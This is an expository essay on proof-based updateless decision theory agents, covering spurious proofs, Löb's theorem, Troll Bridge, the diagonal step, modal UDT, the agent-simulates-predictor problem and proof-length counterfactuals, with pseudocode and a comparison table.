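Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that crossing gives −10, and the agent crosses. An agent that picks the action with the highest provable utility must then also have a proof that crossing gives something better. Together, the two proofs show that it doesn't cross. Since it does cross, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. So if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing gives −10, then crossing gives −10. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic does prove that crossing gives −10, and the agent stays. The diagonal step doesn't seem to help the three-step agent. If it crossed because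 of a disproof of crossing, Peano arithmetic would again be inconsistent, and the bridge would blow up.

*Troll Bridge* objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up. It doesn't treat the refusal as a mistake, since an agent that relies on proofs can't prove that the bridge is safe. Like the earlier example in which U depends on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, this one doesn't refute Slepnev's argument, because one of the actions has no intended proof. No ordinary program can compute this U, either.

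The problem was a response to attempts to define genuine consequences by the length of their proofs. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that if "X implies Y" has a much shorter proof than "X implies not Y", then Y is a genuine consequence of X. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* ends with a variant of its example in which the agent searches only proofs of up to n symbols. The misleading proof that action 1 does not give 10 then has length proportional to log n, while any proof that it does give 10 has more than n symbols. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a modified conjecture, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

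The gap between log n and n is exponential, and Slepnev expected gaps of that kind to make his algorithm fail. But the agent in the variant searches for only one theorem and has no diagonal step, and its U again depends on whether Peano arithmetic is consistent. Nobody appears to have published an ordinary program U that has an intended proof for every action and still makes the three-step agent choose badly.

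## Other ways to set the limit, and the problems they share

Three months before the three-step agent, Slepnev and Nesov had an agent that needed no limit, because it could find out whether a proof exists without searching for it. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives A and U a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof of a statement stops only if there is one, so the oracle can also determine whether a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, proves the statement. The agent works as follows.

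1. If S proves "A()≠a" for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a utility u for which S proves "A()=a implies U()=u". If some action has none, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Here the diagonal step comes first and covers proofs of every length. Two lemmas show that the agent takes only box 2 in Newcomb's problem. The first is that S proves both intended theorems, and the second is that S proves no other utility for either action. As before, if S proved a wrong utility for an action, it would also prove that A doesn't take that action. A would then take it, so S would be unsound. Slepnev confirmed to a reader that S can't prove the second lemma itself. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if S proved that it doesn't prove some statement, it would also prove its own consistency.

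An example shows why consistency isn't enough. Let S be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The axiom is false, but S is consistent by Gödel's second theorem. S proves that S proves everything, including A()≠1. If the diagonal step tests action 1 first, S therefore proves that A returns 1 there, and so that A()≠2. But S doesn't actually prove A()≠1, and the oracle reports this correctly, so A tests action 2, finds that S proves A()≠2, and takes both boxes. S can't refute its earlier theorem by following A's run, as it could with an ordinary program, because it can't verify the oracle's report that no proof exists.

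Slepnev valued the oracle model for its clear notion of optimality, since A returns whichever action S proves to be optimal, if there is one. The wording of U also matters less than it does for the three-step agent, because if S proves that another program is equivalent to U, A can use that proof and choose equally well. In the 5-or-10 problem, A still can't treat U as equivalent to `return 10`, because S can't prove which action A takes. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, rewrote the agent as arithmetic formulas and proved, under a consistency assumption, that it never uses the diagonal step.

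The three-step agent lacks this independence from wording, because its correctness depends on the lengths of proofs. But it is an ordinary program, and it requires only consistency.

### A limit calculated in advance

On 9 March 2012, eleven days before the three-step agent appeared, Nesov published a diagonal step that needs no oracle. The programmer first finds the intended proofs and notes the length k of the longest. If A searches proofs in order of length, it will decide by the time it has checked every proof of length k or less, so the diagonal step only has to keep A from predicting its own action until then.

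But a threshold of k doesn't exclude every spurious theorem, so Nesov raised it to slightly more than 2k. This is enough to cover a disproof that combines a spurious proof with an intended one. For example, if k is 150 symbols and combining the proofs takes another 40, a threshold just above 340 is enough.

The commenter endoself objected that k may depend on the threshold. The threshold is part of A's code, so raising it changes the program that the proofs are about. Nesov agreed that this could happen. The programmer needs a k that is still an upper bound after the threshold is raised.

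Choosing a large enough threshold is easy in Newcomb's problem, because the intended proofs don't analyze A's code and a larger threshold adds only a few digits to that code. But if the only way to prove what U does is to write out A's whole run, no threshold is large enough. The run includes checking every proof up to the threshold, so a proof that writes it out is longer than the threshold.

With the three-step agent, the programmer doesn't need to know k and can choose f without studying U. The agent doesn't fully resolve endoself's objection, because a proof that writes out A's run would also be longer than f(L). When the programmer already knows the intended proofs for a problem, the three-step agent also searches much further than Nesov's.

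### Replacing the oracle with provability logic

Another approach uses lower bounds on utility. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) led to discussion of an agent that collects theorems of the form "A()=a implies U()≥u" for a limited time and acts on the highest bound. It needs no diagonal step, because a proof that the agent doesn't take an action would make that action look arbitrarily good. A comment under the post suggested trying to remove the time limit.

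The obvious way to do so is to have an agent with a suitable oracle consider all such theorems and return an error if there is no highest bound. This agent returns an error on every problem. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent returns an error, it also proves that the agent takes none of the actions, and so it proves every bound for every action. There is then no highest bound, and the agent returns an error. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent returns an error.

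Modal UDT avoids this by starting with a finite list of possible outcomes. Slepnev defined it, and Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains how to translate an oracle program into provability logic. This logic adds the symbol □ to "and", "or" and "not", where □X means that Peano arithmetic proves X.

Take the 5-or-10 problem, where action 2 gives 10, and an agent that tests the worse action first:

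```
def A():
    if Provable("A()=1 implies U()=10"):
        return 1
    if Provable("A()=2 implies U()=10"):
        return 2
    return 1
```

Let X be "A()=2". U returns 10 exactly when X is true. The statement in the first test therefore says that if X is false, X is true, which is just another way of saying X. The statement in the second test says that X implies X, which is always provable. So A returns 2 if and only if Peano arithmetic does not prove that it will:

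X ↔ ¬□X.

This formula defines X in terms of itself. A theorem of provability logic allows such self-reference to be eliminated whenever the agent's formula mentions the agent's action only inside a box. That condition fits an agent that can prove things about U but can't run it. U can run A, so U's formula may mention the action outside a box. In this example, X is equivalent to "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so X is true, and A returns 2 and gets 10.

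An ordinary program can find the equivalent formula and calculate whether it is true, so it doesn't need an oracle to work out what the oracle agent would do.

The first test also shows why modal UDT needs no separate diagonal step. "A()=1 implies U()=10" amounts to "A()≠1", so the test makes A take action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that it won't. In general, a proof that the agent won't take an action would yield a proof that the action leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent would then either take that action, making the first proof's conclusion false, or get the best outcome by taking another action that provably leads to it. Benson-Tilsen's agent gets the same protection by trying the highest utility first.

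The translation requires someone to express U as a formula about the agent's action and what is provable, whereas the three-step agent needs only the program text.

| Agent | How far it searches | What it requires | Computable? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit (2010) | Up to a length set in the code | A consistent system and a large enough limit | Yes | Intended proofs are longer than the limit |
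| Halting oracle (2011) | All proofs, through the oracle | A sound system | No | Some action has no provable utility, so it gives up |
| Finite diagonal step (9 March 2012) | Diagonal step up to slightly more than 2k | A consistent system and an upper bound on k | Yes | k grows with the threshold |
| Three steps (20 March 2012) | Until every action has a proof, then up to f(L) | A consistent system and intended proofs shorter than about f(L) | Yes | An action has no proof, so it runs forever; or spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than intended ones |
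| Modal UDT (explained in 2015) | All proofs, through provability logic | A sound system, finitely many outcomes and a formula for U | Yes | Nothing useful is provable, so it takes a default action |

### Objections to the diagonal step

In 2013, a LessWrong contributor called Karl objected that the order in which agents test their actions can prevent them from cooperating. Suppose two oracle agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma and are identical except that one tests cooperation first in its diagonal step and the other tests defection first. If Peano arithmetic is sound, neither diagonal step finds a disproof, so the order seems irrelevant.

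But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If it were inconsistent, it would disprove every action, so the first agent would cooperate and the second would defect. Peano arithmetic therefore can't prove that if the first agent cooperates, the second does too, and the first agent lacks the theorem that would justify cooperating. The three-step agent seems to face a finite version of this problem. To prove that neither diagonal step finds anything, Peano arithmetic would have to rule out contradictions of length up to nearly f(L), and the earlier estimates suggest that such a proof is much longer than L.

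*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* raises a different objection. Suppose an agent pictures a number exactly when it is about to choose that number. One might prove from scans of its brain that it will picture 5, without first proving anything about its choice. One could also prove that if it chooses 10, it will picture 10. Assuming that it chooses 10 then leads to a contradiction, from which any utility can be proved. According to the post, the diagonal step doesn't prevent this, because the proof is about something correlated with the action, not the action itself.

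The objection seems to fail against most of the agents above. If choosing 10 leads to a contradiction, a few more lines prove that the agent won't choose 10. A diagonal step that covers all proofs, or one that searches up to 10^L, finds this proof. A limit of L+1 might miss it, which is another reason to prefer a fast-growing f. The post's broader complaint is harder to answer. The diagonal step blocks one kind of contradiction but doesn't define what would happen if the agent acted differently.

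The diagonal step is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. Benson-Tilsen explains that for these agents, the problem of spurious proofs becomes the problem of conditioning on an event with probability 0. The step's natural counterpart is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may give the action only an infinitesimal probability.

Later repairs have run into similar questions. A 2021 proposal sets the agent's action by hand, as causal decision theory does. This handles the 5-or-10 problem, but it may not handle problems with several copies of the agent, which proof-based UDT was meant to solve. A 2023 proposal gave agents an oracle to block spurious proofs, although modal UDT already needed neither an oracle nor an explicit diagonal step.

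### Agent simulates predictor

In "agent simulates predictor", the agent does worse because it can work out too much. The problem is a version of Newcomb's in which the predictor is much weaker than the agent:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

P searches proofs up to a modest length N. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that A()=1, and otherwise 2.

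An agent that can search far enough can prove what P returns by writing out P's run. The content of box 2 then looks fixed, and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better, so the agent takes both. If P's proof system is sound, P therefore can't prove that the agent takes only box 2, and the agent gets $1,000, while a program that consists only of `return 1` gets the million.

Slepnev's version gives the predictor one advantage, an axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent. With this axiom, the predictor can prove, without simulating the agent or knowing the amount X in box 2, that the 2010 agent takes both boxes. The agent will prove that taking one box gives X and taking both gives X + 1,000. It could take one box only if it had also proved a higher utility for doing so. That would contradict the theorem that one box gives X, so the agent's proof system would have disproved the action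 the agent took, which the axiom rules out.

A reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev's post on the three-step agent, argued that the diagonal step makes things worse. If P could prove A()=1 in N symbols, A could find the same proof and extend it slightly to prove A()≠2. If the extended proof is shorter than f(L), A returns 2. So a diagonal step that prevents A from proving its own decision also prevents the predictor from proving it.

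Slepnev replied that a predictor with a stronger proof system may have short proofs that the agent lacks. The reader answered that A would still need to prove that taking one box leads to the million. That seems to require a proof that the predictor is right, which depends on the consistency of A's own system. Slepnev said his earlier post on the problem had already rigorously proved that this version of A fails. He suggested finding an algorithm that searches for proofs of some other form.

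A stronger proof system doesn't always make an agent predictable. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a version of modal UDT that uses a stronger system for each successive search, and gives a simple world that refutes a conjecture about what a still stronger predictor could prove.

Nesov proposed making the agent A unable to predict the predictor P. The agent searches briefly for a proof that P returns 1, and takes both boxes if it finds such a proof. This prevents any such proof from being short, but there may still be a short proof that P returns 1 if A takes one box. Wei Dai objected that an agent that checks all proofs up to some length would find the one that simulates P. Nesov replied that the agent would act before it got that far. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat as opponents. Nesov suggested making many kinds of facts unpredictable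 in this way, as long as they remained predictable given the agent's action. He left open the problem of proving that the agent and the predictor would both settle on one box.

One could also blame the problem instead of the agent. P's output depends on how easily P can predict A, so two agents that take the same action can get different amounts. A commenter on the halting-oracle post distinguished "fair" problems, which have easy intended proofs, from "unfair" ones such as this, and said there was no good account of even slightly unfair problems.

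The difficulty also arises without a specially designed predictor. In a 2011 note, later included in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai described two UDT agents playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma, one with 10^100 computation steps and the other with vastly more. While working out the consequences of its own action, the stronger agent is likely to simulate the weaker one. The weaker agent's move then looks fixed to the stronger agent, so defecting looks better.

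An agent might avoid the problem by choosing a policy before it works out what the predictor will do, and then keeping to that policy whatever it finds. UDT agents already don't update on observations, and this approach extends that to mathematical facts. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects that such an agent could follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

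### Proof length and genuine consequences

The three-step agent relies on the first theorem it finds for each action, which would be better justified if a short proof were a sign of a genuine consequence. Readers of the halting-oracle post suggested a test based on this idea, which would reject an implication if its shortest proof worked by disproving the premise or proving the conclusion. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

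The example from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, described earlier, needs no such alteration. Action 2 gives 5, and action 1 gives 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that A()=1 implies U()=10. PA instead proves that A()=1 implies U()=0. It does not prove that A()=1 implies U()≠0, because it can't rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, A's search would succeed, A would return 1, and U would return 0.

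So one implication has a proof, and its opposite has no proof of any length. By Garrabrant's conjecture, getting 0 should be a genuine consequence of action 1. The inconsistency of PA should be one too, because PA also proves that A()=1 implies that PA is inconsistent. But it would be strange if an agent could make arithmetic inconsistent by choosing differently.

The post traces the error to the step from "A returns 1" to "A's search succeeded". The step is logically valid, but it goes from an effect back to its cause. When we ask what would happen if A took action 1, we want to change the action and its effects, but not its causes.

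In the variant where A searches only proofs of up to n symbols, PA can prove that A()=1 implies U()=10. One such proof, too long for A to find, writes out A's run to show that A()≠1, which makes the implication vacuously true. This proof is spurious even though its theorem seems right, and the theorem that seems wrong has a short proof that doesn't start by showing that A won't take the action.

The oracle agent's theorems about actions it doesn't take have a similar weakness. In Newcomb's problem, A takes action 1. S can't rule out that A takes action 2, but only because S can't rule out that S proves A doesn't take action 2, which would trigger the diagonal step. This is harmless unless U's payoff depends on what S can prove, in which case it can cause problems.

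Causal models handle such questions by cutting the links between an event and its causes before changing the event. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein discuss one approach based on graphs and another based on proof search. The graph approach requires someone to decide where to cut. Nesov had run into the same difficulty in the comments on the oracle model, when he considered replacing A throughout the world with an equivalent program that S couldn't analyze. He wrote that anyone who could find every instance of A to replace would already have solved the problem.
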